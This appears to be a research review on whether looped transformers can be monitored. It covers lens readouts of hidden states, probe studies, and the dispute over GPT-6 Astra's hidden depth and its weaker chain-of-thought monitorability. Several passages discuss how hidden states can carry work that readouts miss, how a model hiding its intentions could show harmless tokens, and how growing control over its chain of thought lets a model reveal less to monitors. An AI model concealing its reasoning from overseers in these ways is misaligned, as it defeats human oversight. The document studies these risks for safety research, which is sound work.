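Looping might also make a model easier to monitor. If a model has learned to stop after any number of rounds, its output layer must be able to turn the hidden state into a sensible token after each one. A monitor could record the token the model would have written after every round, even though only the last one appears in the text. An ordinary transformer's middle layers may not be readable this way, because training never connects them directly to the output layer. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) calls looped models "a uniquely transparent form of adaptive compute".

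### Turning a hidden state into a token

The usual method for reading a hidden state is the logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It applies the output layer to a state from the middle of the network, as if no other layers remained. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) uses it on looped transformers in this form:

$$p^{(t)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{Norm}(h^{(t)})\big)$$

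Here h^(t) is the hidden state after round t, Norm is the network's final rescaling step, W_out contains the output layer's weights, and p^(t) gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

In an ordinary network, the result is a rough guide. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that later layers may overwrite the top token, and that information the network relies on may not appear among the top tokens. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska et al., 2026) argues that looped models avoid one source of error, because every round ends at the same point in the network as the final one, so the output layer receives the kind of state it has learned to read.

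The exact method for reading a state depends on the model. According to *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026), Ouro's states can go straight to the final rescaling and the output layer, while Huginn's must first pass through its two closing layers. This second method is called the coda lens.

The argument also depends on how the model was trained. Huginn was trained with random loop counts and Ouro with predictions at every round, but Nanbeige4.2-3B always loops twice and produced garbled text when stopped after one round. Even a model with good readouts may have few of them. Huginn has one every four layers, while the larger Ouro model has one every 48, as many layers as Gemma 3 12B has in total.

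### Huginn choosing among four answers

Cui and Ye ran Huginn for 30 rounds on 260 multiple-choice questions and used the coda lens after each round to read its probability for each of the four answers. One question was what starfish are, given that they aren't fish. Huginn first spread its probability across the options, then gave the highest probability to "fish", and finally switched to the correct answer, "echinoderm".

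Cui and Ye counted a switch as backtracking if one answer led for at least three rounds in a row and a different answer later led for at least three and won. This happened on 32% of the questions. In 72% of these cases, the answer Huginn dropped was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. They compare this with a chance rate of 25%, but their breakdown covers only the three wrong options, so a third is the fairer baseline. About half the switches led to the right answer.

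Huginn's predictions also kept changing for 54% more rounds when the wrong options were plausible than when they were unrelated to the question. When none of the options was correct, its predictions never settled firmly on one.

These results show that readouts can reveal when the model changed its answer partway through, which the final text would not show. The evidence that the early rounds are a search is weaker. Cui and Ye averaged their results over 25 orderings of the answers, so the average would also look like an even spread if Huginn were just biased toward whichever option came first. They report 34% higher accuracy on questions where Huginn backtracked than on the rest, but because the two groups contain different questions, the comparison doesn't show that backtracking caused the higher accuracy.

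### Looking for intermediate results

A list of candidate answers isn't a chain of reasoning. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for the steps themselves. They gave Huginn sums such as (9 + 8) × 2, told it to answer at once, and ran it for 16 rounds. They read the hidden state after each of the block's four layers with both lenses. In one example, the five most probable tokens were:

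| State | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| After the first layer of the block | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
| After the fourth layer of the block | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

The same state can look like arithmetic through one lens and gibberish through the other, so someone using the wrong lens could easily conclude that it contains nothing relevant. This doesn't refute the argument for readouts, which concerns the end of each round, where the coda lens gave numbers nearly every time.

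Lu and colleagues then took 67 problems that Huginn had answered correctly, each with different single digits as its intermediate and final results. If Huginn calculated 2 × 3 + 1 step by step, 6 should become likely first and 7 later. Instead, across the problems, both results rose quickly in rank in the first few rounds, and the final result generally ranked higher. In most examples the two swapped ranks around the sixth round, which might mean that Huginn was revising its answer, but Lu and colleagues found no clear evidence of a hidden chain of thought.

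There may have been little hidden reasoning to find. Huginn got only 19% of the full set of sums right. On GSM8K without written reasoning, it scored 4.9% with 32 rounds and 4.6% with 256. When it wrote out its reasoning, it scored 24.9% under strict marking and 38.1% under more lenient marking.

The small models that Sesodia and colleagues trained to follow links around a ring did work step by step, so they are a better test of the lens. In one eight-round model, the logit lens gave the first point on the route after round one, the second after round two, and so on to the answer. But at each loop count the researchers examined, the lens showed the whole route in only one training run. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained to find a particular value in a hidden state, found every point in most runs on four-hop questions, so the hidden states often contained intermediate results that the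 lens did not show.

Sesodia and colleagues suggest that Lu and colleagues may also have missed steps because they didn't use probes. The difference may also come from training, since the small models had a fixed loop count and a task with a correct result at every step. Probes are limited as a monitoring tool because someone has to know what to look for before training one. That's easy on a ring of 16 points, but much harder when checking whether a model is planning something nobody anticipated.

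### How often the readout changes

In ordinary text, the readout usually stays the same from round to round. One person who experimented informally with Ouro-2.6B reported in an online discussion, without publishing data, that the most probable token was the same after every round at more than 95% of positions, and that many of the changes affected only the phrasing.

Olszowiec and colleagues measured something similar in eight models, using maths problems, arithmetic, harmful and harmless requests, and questions about passages of text. They recorded the first round after which the top token never changed again:

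| Model | Answer tokens settled after round 1 | Later progress |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro, Parcae and Rec-OLMo | 76–89% | 90% by round 2 or 3 on most sets |
| LoopUS | 33% | 96% by round 2 |
| Huginn | 33% | 90% by round 8 to 11 |

Parcae, Rec-OLMo and LoopUS are other open looped models. Rec-OLMo and LoopUS were converted from ordinary models. The Ouro figures are lower than the informal figure, perhaps partly because Olszowiec and colleagues ran Ouro for six rounds although it was trained with four.

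A monitor could use this by flagging the minority of tokens that extra depth changed. But tracking only the top token would miss how the predicted probabilities change after it has settled. In Ouro, Parcae and Rec-OLMo, between 73% and 88% of the total change in those probabilities came after that point, and much of it made the model more confident in its choice.

Olszowiec and colleagues also found some support for the broader claim that looped models are easier to interpret. In the last layer of each block, the attention heads kept much the same roles from round to round. If that holds for the other layers, researchers could study each head once instead of once per round. In an ordinary network of the same effective depth, they would have to study the heads in every layer separately.

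### What a readout leaves out

Each readout is a single token, so it explains very little. A change from "fish" to "echinoderm" shows that Huginn revised its answer, but not why. In a written chain of thought, by contrast, a model can state an assumption, work through it and reject it over many sentences. Keeping the ten most probable tokens would help, but this would still be only a list of possible next words.

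The computation can also bypass the readout, because the model passes its full hidden state to the next round whether or not anyone decodes a token from it. At one position, Huginn's state can hold thousands of times as much information as a token. Learning to stop at any round requires the state to contain a usable next token, but the rest of the state doesn't have to be decodable in this way.

The state can therefore contain intermediate work that its readable guess doesn't show. In Sesodia and colleagues' eight-round model, the output layer gave a probability of at most 10% to points that the route had already passed, but a probe could still find those points for about two more rounds. A list of harmless tokens would be even weaker evidence about a model's intentions, because training teaches the state to show what the model would say next, and a model hiding its intentions might say something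 harmless.

For the same reason, logged readouts don't count as readable points under Redwood Research's definition. Sheffield and colleagues point out that producing tokens alongside the hidden state doesn't reduce a loop's depth. With 32 rounds, Huginn could give a monitor 32 tokens for each token it writes, but its longest hidden chain would still be 132 layers.

Longer readouts wouldn't necessarily solve this. In a natural language autoencoder, one model describes a hidden state in text and another rebuilds the state from that text. Sheffield and colleagues imagine a model that passes all its hidden states through such text. They still count it as opaque, because training rewards text that encodes the state accurately, and the words could drift from their ordinary meanings. If the text allowed near-perfect reconstruction, the model would in effect be passing on the hidden state itself.

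### Evidence from continuous thoughts

The same question applies to models that feed their final hidden state back in as the next input, and some of them are easier to read than Huginn. In February 2026, Liang and Pan examined a three-layer model trained with CODI, which teaches a model to replace written steps with a fixed number of hidden thoughts, in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* The task starts with one number and repeatedly multiplies by the next input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 50. For inputs 7, 9 and 3, the intermediate result is 14 and the answer is 43.

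On problems with two steps, the intermediate result was readable in all six hidden thoughts, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71. To find out whether the model used it, Liang and Pan changed the second input, which made the answer wrong, and then restored the original hidden state at one position at a time. Restoring the first thought recovered about 80% of the answers, and restoring the second recovered about 70% in the earlier layers, but restoring any one of the last four recovered none, even though the result was readable there too.

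With four or more steps, usually only the last intermediate result was readable, and sometimes the last two. The model may have skipped the earlier steps. Multiplying by 10, for example, leaves only five possible remainders after division by 50, so much of what came before no longer affects the answer. When Liang and Pan divided by a prime number instead, which removes this shortcut, the intermediate results became mostly unreadable and accuracy fell.

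Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, got more encouraging results on school maths. They studied CODI and Coconut, Hao and colleagues' method, in models based on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2. For a problem about time spent on puzzles, the numbers 30, 40 and 70 appeared in successive thoughts, matching the steps 10 × 3, 5 × 8 and 30 + 40. Dilgren and Wiegreffe then searched the ten most probable tokens at each thought and found a complete correct solution for up to 65–93% of the problems that the models got right, depending on the model.

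On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answers when they skipped the hidden thoughts entirely, so decoding those thoughts could not have explained the answers.

Both methods train on written solutions, which makes the hidden thoughts more likely to resemble written steps. Huginn's rounds had no such training. Good readability in models trained with these methods is therefore only weak evidence that we could read a looped model that learns to use its rounds from reinforcement learning on final answers alone.

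### Testing whether the readout carries the reasoning

Reading a result from a hidden state doesn't prove that the model uses it, so *Beyond the Training Horizon* pairs the logit lens with experiments that alter the state. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) moves a hidden state from one problem to another at a chosen step, leaves the stored prompt and earlier steps unchanged, and checks whether the answer changes to match the moved state. Sesodia and colleagues' state swaps are similar. These swaps show that the state matters, but they move its readable and unreadable contents together, so they don't show whether the model uses the readable part.

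Separating the two would require replacing the state with its own readout. After each round, the software would decode the most probable token at every position, turn it back into a vector and give that vector to the next round in place of the hidden state. Nothing else from the old state could then reach the next round. A control run would use random vectors instead. If ℓ is the model's average loss on the correct answers, the share of the useful information that the tokens carry is roughly

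$$\frac{\ell_{\text{random}}-\ell_{\text{token}}}{\ell_{\text{random}}-\ell_{\text{normal}}}$$

For example, if the loss is 0.5 normally, 2.5 with random vectors and 0.7 with decoded tokens, the share is 90%. For the looped model in Saunshi and colleagues' proof, the share would be 100%, because its finished steps are already token vectors. None of the studies of trained looped models described here ran this test. The closest result comes from DiffusionGemma, which did just as well when Engels and colleagues reduced each of its vectors to eight tokens.

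The control matters a great deal for Huginn. Olszowiec and colleagues added noise fifty times the size of its starting state, and its answers were largely unaffected because the block receives the prompt again in every round. Replacing the state once, early on, might therefore not hurt the answers even if the token carried no information. The test needs to replace the state after every round, on problems where extra rounds improve the answer.

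A large loss would be harder to interpret, since Huginn has never received token vectors as hidden states and might fail only because they are unfamiliar. Further training could fix that, but could also teach the model to use the tokens as a private code. Researchers could check for such a code by swapping tokens for synonyms, a version of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paraphrase test.

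## GPT-6 Astra and the dispute over how much hidden depth matters

In early September 2026, a press report described OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, as a looped transformer. OpenAI replied that the model is not much deeper than GPT-4, which dates from 2023. It then published tests in which Astra's chain of thought revealed less than its predecessor's. Looping may have made Astra harder to monitor, but the public evidence doesn't show that it did.

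### The report and OpenAI's reply

The dispute began with The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026), published about two days before the model's release. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a long commentary on the release, quotes the article's main passages, which cite a person with knowledge of Astra's development, call the technique recurrent depth or looped transformer, and link it to the research behind Huginn. According to this account, the loss of visible reasoning was not necessarily a serious problem in Astra itself, but people inside OpenAI and elsewhere worried about what would happen if developers took the technique further.

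Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X within hours that the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He also said that monitorability was getting worse for reasons that do not depend on architecture. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an essay written the next day, quotes his statement in full.

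His statement neither confirms nor denies a loop. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model ...*, reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said they had limited the use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. That would confirm a loop, but it is Kahn's paraphrase, and his quotes from Pachocki don't mention loops. Tomek Korbak, first author on the 2025 monitorability paper and now at OpenAI, wrote that the day a leading laboratory trained a recurrent or otherwise unmonitorable model at the largest scale would be one of the darkest in AI, and that this day had not come. He may have meant that Astra has no loop, or that a shallow loop doesn't count. Joshua Achiam, also at OpenAI, declined to confirm or deny the report.

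OpenAI's formal documentation doesn't settle the matter either. The training section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers data and reinforcement learning but not the architecture, and none of the changes OpenAI logged up to 29 September concerns the architecture. Raschka, a machine-learning author who specialises in model architectures, thinks a loop is highly likely, but says Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with up to twice as many ordinary layers.

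Huginn and Ouro can write out their reasoning in natural language, and Astra does. Some coverage made looping sound more drastic than it is. Kahn's article, for example, wrongly describes the final answer as a looped transformer's only output in natural language.

### What "within a factor of two" allows

The statement compares Astra with GPT-4, a model more than three years old whose depth OpenAI has not published. Redwood Research considers it plausible that OpenAI's best models just before Astra were as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. As a hypothetical example, if GPT-4 had 120 layers and its recent successors had 80, a 240-layer Astra would be within a factor of two of GPT-4 but three times as deep as those successors. Ordinary models have been getting deeper at a rate that would triple their depth in about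 five and a half years.

The essay guesses that Astra runs three or four loops, because a single pass is probably somewhat shallower than GPT-4, but by no more than half. Reaching the limit of twice GPT-4's depth would take four passes if each were half as deep as GPT-4, and two if each were equally deep. This assumes that the loop repeats the whole network, but Kahn describes it as covering only a portion. A 100-layer network that repeats only 20 of its layers could run those 20 six times and apply just 200 layers in total. The loop count is therefore even less certain than the depth.

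Pachocki also didn't say whether he was counting one forward pass or a whole answer. The two can differ enormously if rounds share cache entries, although Korbak's remark about recurrent models makes that design unlikely. He also left open whether the figure covers only the loop count in use or includes higher counts that the same weights could run.

### A less informative chain of thought

OpenAI's claim that Astra is harder to monitor rests on tests rather than on its architecture. In these tests, a model misbehaves and a monitor looks for signs of it in the chain of thought, the model's actions, or both. The score is the share of cases the monitor detects. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card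 as describing a "substantial decrease" and reporting lower scores at most output lengths, even for monitors that see everything.

Part of the decline comes from Astra writing less, leaving less to read. OpenAI found that the reasoning was still visible when a task required writing it out. Korbak added that monitors with access to both the reasoning and the actions still work reliably.

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) gives three reasons for the trend. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI has to supervise, which makes it harder to keep the reasoning free of training pressure. They have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning. Better pretraining has also made them much smarter without written reasoning. Pachocki doesn't list architecture, but more layers per token would also make a model smarter without written reasoning, so depth could be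 part of the third reason.

Korbak attributes the drop to a jump in intelligence, not to architecture or to training that rewards particular reasoning text. He found that Astra's control over its chain of thought (its ability to follow instructions about how to write it) grew during reinforcement learning, unlike in earlier models. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the architecture stayed the same during that training, it cannot by itself explain the growth, though it could still affect how much control the model had at the start or how much it gained.

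*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the drop is too large for the earlier trend in capabilities to explain. It lists looping as one possible cause, along with training data that discusses monitoring and accidental training pressure on the reasoning. Raschka suggests that shorter reasoning may be enough to explain the drop. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, uses about 80% more tokens than Sol at similar performance, and he doubts that anyone considers Sol much less interpretable for that reason. But a model might need fewer tokens because it does more computation on each one, so his explanation is also compatible with looping.

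Redwood Research says the cause is unclear and that public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. That claim is fair but weak, since the same evidence is consistent with better training and no loop. If Astra works at more than one loop count, OpenAI could test the effect directly by running the same weights at each count and comparing how much the reasoning reveals.

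### Whether equal depth means equal concern

One response to the report was that looping in itself doesn't matter. The essay cites the commentator thebes, who argues that a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model run once. The essay's author agrees, and guesses that the looped model might be slightly easier to monitor because shared weights restrict what it can compute. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wrote that he wasn't too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but that a slide towards large loop counts would be very bad.

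The unrolling argument supports this view on the limit to hidden work, but it doesn't show that trained models of equal depth use that depth equally well. Saunshi's and Schwethelm's groups report conflicting experimental results on whether they do. If looping helps a model learn multi-step procedures, two models of the same depth could differ in how much they can work out before writing. That is a reason to measure what Astra can do without writing, as well as to ask for its depth.

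### Whether the loop count will rise

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research welcomed Pachocki's figure but pointed out that it is consistent with depth being a "dial" that OpenAI has set low for now. He asked whether the company could easily deploy Astra at much greater depth with better results, perhaps after a little fine-tuning. He also asked whether Astra had made a large or above-trend jump in its ability to reason without writing, and whether the new design makes it natural to scale up depth in the next training run. He wrote that the development is a lot less concerning if there are only a few loops and adding more wouldn't help much.

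The essay gives an economic reason to take the adjustable loop count seriously. A developer who wants a deeper ordinary network has to pay for the extra depth throughout training. A developer of a looped network can train with few loops and add more later, if the model still works with them. Several experts told Kahn they were less worried about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might copy and extend the technique.

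So far, research gives developers little reason to use many loops. Ouro got worse when Zhu and colleagues ran it past four rounds, and most of Huginn's gains came well before its 32nd round. According to Raschka, the makers of Nanbeige4.2-3B chose two loops because more brought only small gains and made training slower and less stable. The essay lists Loopie, with 20 billion parameters, as the largest looped model published by July 2026, and it also uses two loops. This information comes from a literature summary that the essay's author had an AI model write, without having read most of the papers.

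A shallow loop can reduce training compute, however. Raschka describes *SMELT*, a September 2026 paper on mixture-of-experts models with up to 54 billion parameters outside the embeddings. Its looped models run the middle half of their layers twice. They are narrower, to offset the extra computation, and have more experts, to restore the parameter count. The paper estimates that they reach the same loss with 6.8% to 18% less training compute. Schwethelm and colleagues' looped models did worse at equal compute, but they stored fewer parameters. Savings like *SMELT*'s would explain why a company might adopt two or three loops without planning to use hundreds. That incentive could change if reinforcement learning on hard problems rewards deeper computation per token.

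Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to help set an industry standard for monitorability. OpenAI has promised not to accept further losses of monitorability beyond a limit without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but the pledge quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor* doesn't specify the limit.

People within OpenAI disagree about whether such a standard makes sense. Achiam thinks readable reasoning was always too fragile to serve as a long-term safeguard. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that eventual failure is no reason to break a useful tool before there is a replacement.

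### Long calculations with no written reasoning

Greenblatt's question about a jump in hidden reasoning is the easiest to test from outside. One informal benchmark, LatentMathBench, gives a model the starting values of a few variables and a long list of instructions that change them. The model must give one final value without writing any reasoning. In one example, a, b, c and d start at 8, 9, 2 and 3. The first four of 20 instructions set b to b − d, d to a + 1, b to b − c and c to d − b, which gives 6, 9, 4 and 5 in turn.

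After each instruction, the prompt contains a comment with a gap where the new value would go. The model can use these gaps to work out intermediate results, although it can't write anything there. The benchmark's author confirmed that Astra used no reasoning tokens.

The score is the length of calculation that a model gets right half the time. Astra's score was about four times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and seven times that of GPT-4. The comparison covers only OpenAI models because Anthropic's service blocked the requests.

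The author then noticed that Astra could sometimes predict the answer to a long, simple calculation without doing every step. Multiplication and division make this easier because some results are much more likely than others. Two more versions of the test avoid this problem. One only swaps values between variables, and the other uses addition, subtraction and XOR, an operation that compares two numbers bit by bit. All the models scored lower on these versions, but Astra still led by a factor of about three.

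The author concedes that this doesn't by itself prove anything about the architecture, but argues that depth must be a poor guide to serial reasoning if a model at most twice as deep as GPT-4 can do so much better. The second point is sound, and it also makes the score weaker evidence of a loop. Training affects how well a model uses its layers, and GPT-5.6 Sol already scored almost twice as high as GPT-4.

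Some of these tasks also have parallel shortcuts. A network can combine swaps in pairs, as it can with shuffles. In Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments, handling twice as many shuffles took only about five more layers. If Astra does something similar, it might need only about ten extra layers to score four times as high, with or without a loop.

The benchmark's author had in mind a design in which shared cache entries carry hidden results from one token to the next. The test is poorly suited to detecting this design, because the entries can carry results this way only while a model generates text, and nearly all the work in the test has to happen while the model reads the prompt. A score, whether high or low, is therefore weak evidence about whether a model has a shared cache.

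### Time horizons without a chain of thought

A broader test measures how long a task a model can do without written reasoning, in terms of the time it takes a person. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. *Think Fast* (Gould, Ward and colleagues, 2026) estimated these horizons for earlier models, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* repeats the exercise for Astra on 37 of its benchmarks. The figures below are percentages of correct answers:

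| Test | GPT-5.5 | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, abstract puzzles | 28 | 92 |
| ARC-AGI-2, harder puzzles | 1 | 55 |
| Chains of up to ten lookups | 63 | 100 |
| Competition maths | 39 | 77 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |

Astra improved most on tasks that seem to need several steps in a row, though it gained little on Sudoku. Turning these scores into a single horizon is difficult because Astra got at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, and the suite has few long tasks on which it would fail. The result for the 31 short-answer benchmarks depends heavily on how the researchers handle this:

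| Method | Astra's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Use the scores as they are | 2.5 hours |
| Add ten invented benchmarks of 2 to 96 hours and assume Astra scores zero | 19 minutes |
| Remove benchmarks where scores hardly vary | 9 minutes |

The researchers estimate that Astra's horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, with outer limits of 8 minutes and an hour. GPT-5.5's was 3.0 minutes, so Astra's would be five to thirteen times as long. But the interval for GPT-5.5 runs from under a minute to 62 minutes, and the estimate for Astra depends on failures that the researchers assumed rather than observed. They also gave Astra a different system prompt, which may have helped it. The accuracy table is firmer evidence of a large improvement than either horizon estimate.

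The UK AI Security Institute independently put Astra's horizon at 30 minutes on maths alone. It warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training and that the institute had little time for testing. Both results fit Greenblatt's remark, quoted by Semafor, that Astra appears to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head". They also suggest a jump above the trend, since *Think Fast* had predicted a horizon of more than 7 minutes by 2028 and about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

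These tests measure more than serial depth. When the researchers added 500 meaningless counting tokens to the prompt, Astra's score on competition maths rose by about 12 points. The tokens allow more parallel computation but add no serial depth. A model can therefore improve at answering without written reasoning by making better use of parallel computation, or by recognising more problems immediately.

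### How much hidden depth is too much

The safety researcher Fabien Roger proposed one threshold in *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text?*, which the essay on Astra quotes. By his definition, a model relies mainly on text if every path of more than 100,000 serial operations passes through a format made mostly of words. The words have to make sense to some human readers, but they don't have to be faithful to the model's reasoning. Roger put a GPT-3 forward pass at about 400 operations, so the threshold allows about 250 such passes, or 24,000 layers, without text.

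No looped model described here comes close to that for a single token. A model that passes hidden states from token to token could reach it quickly. At the same four operations per layer, a 24-layer full-bandwidth transformer would reach it after about 1,000 tokens. Roger's threshold therefore separates the two designs well, but it would allow a very large increase in loops.

Any limit on the number of operations also has to specify what counts as an operation. Roger's figure implies only about four operations per layer, while Redwood Research counts every level of every long sum. By Redwood's formula, a GPT-3 forward pass has a depth of about 8,000, so a limit of 100,000 operations would allow only twelve passes.

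Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, objects that limits of this kind are far too loose. Specialists in circuit complexity have told him that a bound on depth has to be very low to achieve much. If a model can go through something like hundreds of steps between tokens, he considers it a "fake bound". The essay's author takes him to mean layers, since existing models already exceed hundreds of elementary operations. Circuit theory supports Irving on parallel problems, where 85 layers could in principle track a million shuffles. For long chains of steps without a shortcut, a limit of a few hundred layers still rules out a great deal. His objection also applies to deep ordinary transformers, so it is an argument against relying on depth limits in general, not against loops in particular.

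An alternative is to ask how much ability each extra layer buys. The essay reports an estimate from *Think Fast*, based on open models, that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the horizon without written reasoning. If that relationship held at every size, it would mean

$$\text{horizon} \propto \text{layers}^{\,\log 2/\log 1.3} \approx \text{layers}^{2.6}$$

Doubling the layers would then multiply the horizon by about six, and tripling them by about eighteen. Raising the horizon from GPT-5.5's 3 minutes to between 15 and 40 minutes would take 1.8 to 2.7 times as many layers, close to the two- or threefold increase that Redwood Research considers possible for Astra.

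The match is suggestive, but the estimate is weak evidence. The essay's author, who worked on *Think Fast*, warns of several confounders and has little confidence in the exact number. Model size is probably one confounder. By Redwood's fourth-root trend, an open model with 1.3 times the layers typically uses almost three times as many parameters per token. Some of the apparent benefit of depth may come from those parameters or from better training. A loop adds layers without adding parameters, and the author expects it to lengthen the horizon more slowly than new layers would.
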